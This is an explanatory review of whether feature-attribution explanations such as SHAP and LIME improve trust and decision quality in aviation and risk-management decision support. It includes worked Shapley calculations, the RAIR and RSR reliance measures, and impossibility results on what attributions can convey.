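# Do explanations of individual predictions make safety-critical decision support more trustworthy? Evidence from aviation and risk management

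## The claim about explanations, and how it can be tested

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction, score, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, child protection agencies use them to rank reports of possible abuse, and airports use them to judge the state of a runway. Many now run on machine learning models too complicated for their users to follow, so designers have added explanations, which are software-generated reasons for the model's predictions.

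For example, an airport operator may have to decide on a winter night whether a runway can stay open. One version of the screen shows "slippery: 40 percent" without reasons, which is a bare output. A second version shows the same figure with three factors under it: dry snow on ice and an air temperature close to zero, which both raised the estimate, and a low dew point, which lowered it.

The three factors are a local explanation, which explains why a model gave one particular output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs, for instance that deeper snow generally raises the predicted risk. An operator could study a global explanation once, during training, whereas a local one changes with every prediction. The widely used methods SHAP and LIME produce feature attributions, which are local explanations that give each input factor a number for its share in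 the output. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change.

Many designers think the second screen is better. In *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings*, Midtfjord, De Bin and Huseby (2021) present a runway system they built with data from Oslo Airport. They argue that local explanations make a system much more useful than predictions alone, especially in risk management, where trust matters most. They expect operators to trust a prediction when they can see its basis. They say operators can also use the explanations to check that the sensors and models work and to see which maintenance would make the runway less slippery.

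That argument contains several claims, which call for different tests:

- The operator trusts the system more. A questionnaire can establish this.
- The operator trusts the system when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. A test needs predictions of both kinds, and someone has to know which were which.
- The operator makes better decisions. Here the researcher compares decisions with the truth, counting both the slippery runways that stayed open and the good ones that closed.
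- The operator knows what to do. The test is whether the operator picks a remedy that works, such as sweeping, de-icing or holding back flights.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. A fluent but empty explanation might raise trust and do nothing else. An operator might learn to spot the system's mistakes and still not know how to treat the runway. The reason for a prediction can also be a poor guide to action. In the Oslo model, sand on the runway raised the predicted slipperiness, probably because crews spread sand only when the surface is already slippery, as Midtfjord and colleagues suggest. An operator who read that factor as advice would decide not to spread sand on a slippery runway.

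### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from using the word "trust" for trust, reliance and trustworthiness. The standard account, Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*, 2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the advice. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), in a review of the philosophical and psychological literature, describes trustworthiness as a property of the thing that a person trusts. It can vary from one task to the next.

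On these definitions, the common claim that explanations make a system "more trustworthy" needs qualifying, because adding three factors to the runway screen does not change the prediction or its accuracy. The explanation can make the person and machine together more dependable, but only if the person uses it to catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

Trust and reliance also differ in practice. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They also list workload and self-confidence as factors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. The two are still related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on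 an AI system did follow its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (.425), so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A survey in which operators praise an explained system is therefore poor evidence of how they will act on its next alert.

Lee and See argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. They cite the pilots of an Airbus A320, who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

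Two more terms in their account matter for explanations of single predictions. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a runway system is excellent in dry snow and poor in freezing fog, and the operator trusts it only slightly less in fog, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system or moment in time. Someone who keeps a steady, middling level of trust because the system is right most of the time may trust it the right amount on average, but too much or too little for tonight's estimate. Local explanations are supposed to help with this problem because each one describes a single prediction.

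Whether explanations succeed depends on what the reader takes from them. Lee and See distinguish between information about a system's performance, such as its record of right and wrong calls, and information about its process, or how it works. A local explanation is process information. Lee and See write that people tend to trust automation when its workings are understandable and seem suited to the task. But a model whose workings seem suitable can still be wrong about tonight's runway, and its explanation then lends support to the error.

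### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. To measure both, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide twice, once before seeing the system's advice and once after. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct. Simply counting how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice would be misleading, because a person who ends up agreeing with the system may have held the same view all along.

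These cases yield two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. Someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

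RAIR and RSR are kept separate because an explanation that only makes people more compliant can raise or lower the number of correct final decisions, depending on the mix of cases. Suppose that adding reasons to a bare output raises RAIR from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowers RSR from 0.50 to 0.35. Suppose also that there are 40 cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI right, and 20 in which the person is first right and the AI wrong. With the bare output, people get 24 of the 40 and 10 of the 20 right, for a total of 34. With the explanation, they get 30 and 7 right, for a total of 37. If the AI is instead right in 20 cases and wrong in 40, the explanation lowers the total from 32 to 29.

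| Cases of disagreement | Correct with bare output | Correct with explanation | Correct if the person always follows the AI | Correct if the person never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 40, person right in 20 | 34 | 37 | 40 | 20 |
| AI right in 20, person right in 40 | 32 | 29 | 20 | 40 |

The explanation had the same effect in both rows. It made people defer to the AI more often, which helped when the AI was a good adviser and did harm when it was a bad one. A good adviser here is one that is right more often than the unaided user, so a system that is right 90 percent of the time would be a bad adviser for a specialist who is right 95 percent of the time alone. Cases where both are right or both are wrong affect their scores equally, so the gap between 40 and 20 is the number of correct answers by which the AI beats the unaided person. Multiplying that gap of 20 by the shift of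 0.15 gives the gain of 3.

As the last two columns show, the explanation improves decisions in the top row, but people would have done even better by accepting every recommendation. In the bottom row, they would have done best with the system switched off. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, calling reliance appropriate only when person and system together outperform either one alone. Compliance alone cannot meet this standard, because people have to tell right advice from wrong to outperform both.

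Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version of the point for choices between two options, and their version needs no first answer from the person. Let *p* be the share of AI recommendations that are right and *A* the share that people follow. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is

(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *A*.

For a system that is right 70 percent of the time, raising *A* from 50 to 90 percent lifts accuracy from 50 to 66 percent, without anyone getting better at judging the advice. Full compliance yields only the system's own 70 percent. When *p* is below one half, a case that Schoeffer and colleagues leave aside, more compliance lowers accuracy. If a study finds better decisions with explanations, the reason may therefore be only that people complied more often with a system that was usually right.

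Real experiments produce this pattern. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked participants to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, of which the AI had 14 right. Compared with people who saw bare alerts, those with a dashboard of explanations had a higher RAIR (0.50 against 0.35), a much lower RSR (0.29 against 0.57) and higher accuracy (0.74 against 0.62). But most of the alerts were right, and the same loss of independence would have hurt accuracy if most had been wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 320 people. Written explanations made participants follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and accuracy did not measurably change.

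Explanations do not always work this way. When Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, highlighting the words behind each AI prediction raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39. RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a difference well within chance. Trust ratings stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour. The result is encouraging but modest, since people with AI advice still did not do significantly better than people alone.

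Both measures have a practical weakness because they require people to make a first decision before seeing the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions the recommendation arrives with the task, and that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. Results from this research also may not carry over to experienced air traffic controllers, since 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used novices.

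### Why aviation and risk management are good tests

Errors in both fields are serious, and missed hazards and false alarms do different amounts of harm. Midtfjord and colleagues cite seven passenger aircraft that ran off runways in the United States in 2019 in bad weather and poor runway conditions, and an accident in India in August 2020 that killed both pilots and 19 passengers. They regard a missed hazard as the worse mistake for a runway warning system, but add that people may stop taking a system seriously if it warns too often. In child protection, a missed hazard leaves a child in danger, while a false alarm puts a family through an unnecessary investigation. Counting correct decisions, as the table above does, gives both kinds of error equal weight, so decisions can become more accurate overall and still be less safe.

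Air traffic controllers, pilots, credit officers and social workers are also professionally accountable for their decisions and cannot pass the blame to a score. They therefore have a motive to question the score that a paid volunteer sorting hotel reviews lacks. They also have a use for explanations that has little to do with accuracy, because they may have to justify a decision to a supervisor, a customer or a court.

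A controller with two aircraft on converging paths may have seconds to decide, a fraud analyst with a suspicious payment some minutes, and a social worker assessing a family several weeks. If explanations help by giving people something to check, they should help more when people have time to check it. In the tower or the cockpit, reading an explanation takes attention away from the traffic.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Mathematical results limit what a feature attribution can convey. Published aviation systems show what designers put on the screen, and laboratory experiments, simulator trials, interviews and operational records show what people do with it. Studies of working fraud, credit and child-safety assessors test the claim in risk management. The law determines which explanations organisations in both fields must provide.

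## How a feature attribution is calculated

A feature attribution divides a single prediction among the model's inputs. If a runway model estimates a 3 percent chance of slippery conditions on average and 40 percent tonight, the attribution divides the extra 37 percentage points among snow depth, temperature and the other inputs. SHAP does this with a rule from game theory. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near tonight's conditions.

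### The Shapley rule

Dividing the 37 points among the factors is hard because they interact. Snow may have little effect on a mild afternoon but a large one near freezing, so the effect of learning the snow depth depends on what else is known. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of dividing a sum that players earn together. Under his rule, players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the rule to machine learning in 2010, and it became widely used after Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

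In SHAP the players are the input factors, and a factor joins when its value becomes known. While a factor is unknown, SHAP uses the model's average prediction over the values that the factor might have. An invented runway model with three factors gives eight such averages:

| Known factors | Estimated chance of slippery conditions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Snow depth | 0.10 |
| Temperature | 0.06 |
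| Sanding | 0.08 |
| Snow depth and temperature | 0.30 |
| Snow depth and sanding | 0.20 |
| Temperature and sanding | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.40 |

Three factors can become known in six orders. If snow depth comes first, the estimate rises from 0.03 to 0.10, so snow adds 0.07. If temperature comes next, the estimate rises to 0.30 and temperature adds 0.20. Sanding then adds the last 0.10. The other five orders work the same way:

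| Order | Snow depth adds | Temperature adds | Sanding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, temperature, sanding | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Snow, sanding, temperature | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature, snow, sanding | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Temperature, sanding, snow | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Sanding, snow, temperature | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sanding, temperature, snow | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.17** | **0.12** | **0.08** |

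The averages in the last row are the attributions. They sum to 0.37, which is 0.40 minus 0.03.

Snow depth adds between 0.07 and 0.26 to the estimate, depending on when it becomes known, and its attribution of 0.17 is a compromise between these. An operator cannot use 0.17 to predict how far the estimate would fall if crews cleared the snow. Treating the snow depth as unknown again would lower the estimate by 0.26, to 0.14. Clearing the runway would instead change the depth to zero, and finding the effect of that would require running the model again with the new value, as a counterfactual explanation does.

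The general formula for the attribution of factor *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [*k*! (*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* and *i*) − *v*(*C*)].

Here *n* is the number of factors, and *C* is any combination of factors other than *i*, including the empty one. *C* contains *k* factors, and *v*(*C*) is the average prediction when only those factors are known. Σ means the sum over every possible *C*. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the factors in which exactly those in *C* come before *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the average prediction when it joins *C*.

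For snow depth, the first bracket is 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/6 when only temperature is known, 1/6 when only sanding is known and 1/3 when both are. The attribution is 1/3 × 0.07 + 1/6 × 0.24 + 1/6 × 0.12 + 1/3 × 0.26, which again comes to 0.17.

### Why this rule and no other

Other rules could also divide the 0.37. Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley's is a proof about methods that give each factor one number and add the numbers up. Once the designer has settled how to treat unknown factors, only the Shapley rule has all three of these properties:

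- **Local accuracy.** The baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. The user can check that the list accounts for the whole estimate, although a screen that shows only the largest few factors gives this up.
- **Missingness.** A factor that is missing from the input gets an attribution of zero, so the user never sees credit going to information that the model did not have.
- **Consistency.** If a designer changes the model so that a factor contributes more, whatever the other factors are, its attribution does not fall. Without this property, a user could not assume that a larger number means a larger role.

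Some simpler attribution methods are inconsistent, meaning they can give a feature less credit in a model where it matters more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small decision trees that score disease risk from fever and cough. The first gives 80 points to a patient with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. The second is the same except that a cough adds 10 points. An older heuristic follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each symptom with the change in the average score at the split on that symptom. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first tree but 25 in the second. The Shapley rule gives cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

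The rule also seems to match how people divide credit in simple cases. When the same researchers asked 34 people online to split the first model's 60-point rise above average between the two symptoms, most favoured the equal split that the Shapley rule gives. Lundberg and Lee had found similar agreement in two other small puzzles. Nobody in these studies had to use an attribution to make a decision.

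### Making the calculation affordable

Three factors give eight combinations to evaluate, and every further factor doubles the number. The Oslo runway system has 151 input variables, which makes about 3 × 10⁴⁵ combinations. Sampling some of the combinations and estimating the rest avoids evaluating them all, but the estimates are slow to compute and vary from run to run. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Explainable AI for Trees* that reliable estimates for 10,745 visits by kidney patients would have taken almost two days of processor time.

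Tree SHAP avoids the problem for models built from decision trees, such as the Oslo system. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input (for example, whether the snow is deeper than 5 mm) and ends at a leaf, which holds a score. The model adds up the scores from many trees, 50 to 250 at Oslo. If a test depends on an unknown factor, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

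Doing this separately for every combination of features would take as long as before. Tree SHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of all combinations would reach each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each size of combination, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. It then adds up each feature's Shapley values from the individual trees, which gives the feature's Shapley value for the sum of the trees.

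For *T* trees with up to *L* leaves each, *M* factors and a maximum depth of *D* questions, the work falls from order *TL*2ᴹ to order *TLD*². With 100 factors and a depth of 10, the multiplier of *TL* falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. The 2018 paper reports explaining one prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The result is exact, so an operator who reloads the screen sees the same numbers.

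The designer still has to choose how to fill in the unknown factors. The official SHAP documentation describes two options for tree models. One uses the branch shares from training, as described above. The other draws replacement values from a background dataset, with a suggested size of 100 to 1,000 examples. Midtfjord and colleagues use replacement values without accounting for the links between factors, because they want to explain how their model works. The two options can give different numbers when factors are correlated, as weather measurements usually are.

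### Probabilities and log-odds

The runway example used probabilities, but many systems calculate attributions in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it.

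XGBoost, the tree method behind the Oslo system, adds up the scores of its trees to get a total, *f*, and then converts *f* to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Tree SHAP explains sums of trees, so it explains *f*, which is in log-odds. The SHAP documentation gives log-odds as the default for XGBoost classifiers and notes that users must convert the sum before comparing it with a probability. The attributions for Oslo's slippery-or-not model are also in log-odds.

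Only the total log-odds can be converted directly to a probability, because a given change in log-odds has no fixed value in percentage points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a borrower whose estimated risk of default rises from 10 to 20 percent. This multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises the log-odds by 0.81. The same increase in log-odds would raise an estimate of 3 percent to 6.5 percent, and one of 50 percent to 69 percent. An operator who reads "+0.81" as 81 percentage points, or as any fixed number of points, will misjudge the feature's effect.

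The scale also affects the factors' relative importance. Converting the eight runway estimates to log-odds and applying the Shapley rule again gives snow depth 1.39, temperature 0.90 and sanding 0.78. Sanding's attribution rises from two-thirds of temperature's to almost nine-tenths. In other cases the order of the factors changes, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows by comparing the two scales.

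Even the sign of an attribution can depend on whether the model's output is expressed in log-odds or as a probability. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) analyse a simple two-factor model whose average prediction is above 50 percent. When both factors have exactly their average values, each gets an attribution of zero in log-odds but a positive one in probability, because uncertainty about a factor pulls the average probability towards 50 percent. Learning the factor's value removes that pull, even if the value is average. Kumar and Chandran find further disagreements when they explain the final yes-or-no decision, and conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

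Probabilities are easier to read than log-odds, and the SHAP software can explain them directly if the designer supplies a background dataset. But they work badly when a model is almost certain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examines AI decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. Near 1, even strong evidence barely changes the probability, so the attributions are small. Attributions calculated on log-odds don't shrink in this way. The better scale therefore depends on the system, and the screen should show which scale the explanation uses.

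Because only 2.57 percent of the landings in the Oslo data were slippery, Midtfjord and colleagues rescale the displayed probabilities so that the average appears as 50 percent. Their example screen shows a 60 percent chance of slippery conditions. If the rescaling multiplies the odds by a constant, which is one simple method, that 60 percent corresponds to about 4 percent on the model's own scale. An operator who read the displayed figure as the actual probability would greatly overestimate the chance of a slippery landing.

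### How LIME works

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a year before SHAP, needs no access to the inside of the model. It assumes that even a very complicated model behaves roughly like a simple one within a small enough neighbourhood. To explain a prediction, it takes these steps:

1. Describe the input in terms that a person can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches of a photograph are visible.
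2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing some of the words or patches at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Select a small number of words or patches, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from these alone, with the closest copies counting most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. A positive coefficient means that the word or patch raised the output in this neighbourhood. In the paper's notation, the explanation of input *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

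*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the original model and π holds the weights from step 4. The term *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. It is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs for each copy, each multiplied by that copy's weight. The term Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any *g* that uses more than a chosen number of factors, so the user sees a short list.

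The weight of a copy at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The designer chooses σ, the measure of distance and the length of the list. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a 1,000-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes.

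Lundberg and Lee show that the regression in step 5 produces Shapley values if it gives the copies particular weights, which are highest for copies with almost everything or almost nothing removed. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so its attributions may not add up to the prediction and can differ from SHAP's.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly if the original model is strongly non-linear even close to *x*, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that, on one language task, the linear model behind a SHAP explanation typically accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in the probabilities. It accounted for 33 percent in log-odds, though the two figures are not directly comparable. SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction however poor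 the fit, so their sum does not show how well they describe the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

### The original experiments with users

The claim that explanations like these help people judge a model goes back largely to three experiments in the 2016 LIME paper. In the first, online workers chose between two programs that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". One had learned from accidental clues in the message headers, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of its training examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. The researchers had removed many such clues from the other program's training data.

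The flawed program was more accurate than the other on held-out messages from the same source (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0). The workers saw six-word explanations for six documents and had to pick the program that would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers. In every version, most picked the right program, and they did best with LIME explanations of documents chosen to cover many different words. Every version included explanations, so no group judged the programs from their outputs alone.

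In the second experiment, workers without machine learning expertise tried to repair the flawed program by marking words for it to ignore. Ten people began, and the researchers retrained the program on each person's choices. Five new people then worked on each of the ten results, and five more on each result of that round, for a total of 250 programs. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved. When the documents were well chosen, the workers removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers had marked 174 of those words.

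In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

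The students rightly trusted the bad model less after seeing the explanations, but the evidence is limited. The sample was small, as the researchers note, and the same students answered before and after, with no comparison group. Because they saw only a bad model, the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have preserved their trust in a good one.

All three experiments tested whether people can judge or repair a whole model, with time to study several explanations. An airport operator has to judge a single prediction, and the paper tested that task only with simulated users. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the words in product reviews as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed. The simulated users judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with three other methods, but they recognised every untrustworthy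 word that an explanation listed, whereas a real operator has no list of misleading factors to check against.

In one example from the paper, an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME showed that it had relied on the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That trust may be justified for the classifier as a whole, but a user who trusted this prediction would be overrelying on it. Later experiments, including the one by Marusich and colleagues, complicated the early results.

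### What an attribution tells the user

Each SHAP attribution describes a difference from a baseline, so its meaning depends on the baseline chosen. In the runway example, the baseline was the average over all conditions, 0.03, and snow depth was the leading factor. If the designer instead compares tonight only with other nights that had the same snow depth, the model and its prediction stay the same, but the baseline becomes 0.10. The remaining 0.30 is split between temperature (0.20) and sanding (0.10). Snow depth gets no attribution because it no longer distinguishes tonight from the comparison group.

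Sudjianto and Burakov found this effect in simulated credit data. One rejected applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the main reason for the worse score. When the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average, the main reason was the use of revolving credit. Both answers are correct for their comparisons, but they could lead the applicant to work on different problems.

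An attribution also describes the model. Midtfjord and colleagues warn that their SHAP values show how the model works, not how the weather and runway treatments are related to slipperiness. A correctly computed explanation can therefore give sanding a positive attribution regardless of how sand affects the runway.

An attribution also does not show how likely the prediction is to be right. *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) used LIME and SHAP to explain a prediction about a simulated engine. The model predicted that a component would last another 148.35 cycles, and the true figure was 151. Both explanations listed the sensor readings that had raised or lowered the estimate. But the most accurate model in the study was wrong by 28 cycles on average. A prediction that missed by 50 cycles would have come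 with the same kind of list, and its SHAP values would have added up just as exactly.

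## What mathematics shows about the limits of attributions

An operator who sees a list of factors beside a prediction may want to know which readings the model used, what would change the estimate, or whether the list would stay the same after engineers retrain the model. Researchers can show mathematically, without a user study, which of these questions the operator can answer from an attribution. Much of this research uses models small enough to work through by hand.

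### Correlated factors

A hypothetical model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, as the readings of two thermometers on the same mast might be. Each input averages 0, and in the case being explained each is 1. The prediction is therefore 1 above average, and SHAP has to divide that 1 between the two inputs.

The result depends on how SHAP fills in unknown factors. The interventional version draws a missing value from all of that factor's past values, regardless of the known factors. The conditional version draws only from cases that match the known factors. If only x₂ is known, the interventional version averages over all values of x₁ and gets 0, whereas the conditional version uses only cases with the same x₂, and in all of these x₁ is 1.

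| Known inputs | Average prediction, interventional | Average prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, learning x₂ never changes the prediction, so x₁ gets the whole 1. In the conditional column, whichever input becomes known first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets one half.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a yes-or-no version of this example to argue for the interventional method. They object that the conditional method credits an input that the model ignores. Their argument distinguishes the outside temperature from the number entered into the program, since an engineer can change the number without changing the weather and so find out how the program uses its inputs. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages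 and used interventional ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the correct choice.

The interventional method also has a weakness, which is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as deep dry snow on a warm afternoon. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still enter the averages. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional method in risk management for this reason, arguing that the interventional method can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated factors.

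SHAP's own developers reply that the choice of method depends on the question. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend the interventional method for explaining a particular model and the conditional one for learning about the world through a model. They tested both uses. For the first, they trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's factors by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them in turn with the population average. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because in a linear model like theirs, the interventional attribution equals the change from setting a factor to its average.

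For the second use, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The trained model had picked only a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional method passed some of those genes' credit to the ones the model had left out.

The same spreading of credit can help an auditor. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,535 survey participants without using body mass index, the conditional method still gave body mass index a share. A bank could use this to notice that a credit model relies indirectly on a characteristic the bank deliberately excluded. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also offers a way to separate a factor's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effects, but the designer has to supply knowledge of how the factors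 influence one another.

The interventional method, which Midtfjord and colleagues chose for the Oslo system, suits operators who use explanations to check sensors. A conditional explanation might attribute half of a prediction to a thermometer that the model does not use, and the operator might then send a technician to the wrong instrument. Both methods present factors in the same format, so the operator needs to know which one produced the list.

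Even an attribution that accurately describes the model can give importance to a factor unrelated to the hazard. Suppose a friction sensor reads too high when its housing is warm, and the model corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the housing temperature. The temperature then improves the model's prediction, even though it may have no statistical link to slipperiness. Statisticians call such a factor a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both versions of SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give suppressor variables some importance. An operator who reads the attributions as a list of hazards would mistake the housing temperature for one.

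### An impossibility theorem

A user who reads that snow depth raised the estimate may infer that a little less snow would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that such inferences may be no better than guesses.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each factor, each factor's attribution depends only on its own function.

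The user wants to know how the prediction responds when one factor moves slightly and the others stay put. There are two hypotheses, for instance that the prediction rises with snow depth and that it falls. The user may apply any decision rule, but the rule sees only the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues score a rule by its chance of being right under each hypothesis, taking the least favourable model each time. They call the two chances specificity and sensitivity, and the theorem states that

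specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip already reaches 1, with one half for each, and so does always answering "rises", which scores 1 and 0.

Three invented runway models show why. Each uses only snow depth, and the baseline consists of snow-free nights.

| Snow depth | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (baseline) | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| 4 mm | 38% | 42% | 38% |
| 5 mm (tonight) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
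| 6 mm | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| **Attribution of snow depth tonight** | **37 points** | **37 points** | **0 points** |

Models A and B give the same prediction and the same attribution, but removing a millimetre of snow would lower A's estimate and raise B's. Models A and C behave identically around 5 mm, yet snow depth gets 37 points in one and zero in the other. This happens because completeness ties the attribution to the difference between tonight's prediction and the baseline prediction, and a model's behaviour on snow-free nights doesn't determine its slope at 5 mm.

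The theorem assumes that the factor can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Tree models such as the Oslo system change in steps, so the theorem as written does not cover them, but trees could reproduce all three models in the table.

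The theorem concerns the least favourable model, and training on real data should rarely produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two further results that do not depend on such a model. In one very simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and checked the attributions for 20 examples against the networks' behaviour. They tested whether the attributions could show if raising or lowering a factor would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

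LIME, which is not complete, and gradients, which measure the slope of the output directly, both did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to chance on images. The experiments did not include tree models, so they do not show how often an attribution from a system like Oslo's would mislead someone about the effect of a small change.

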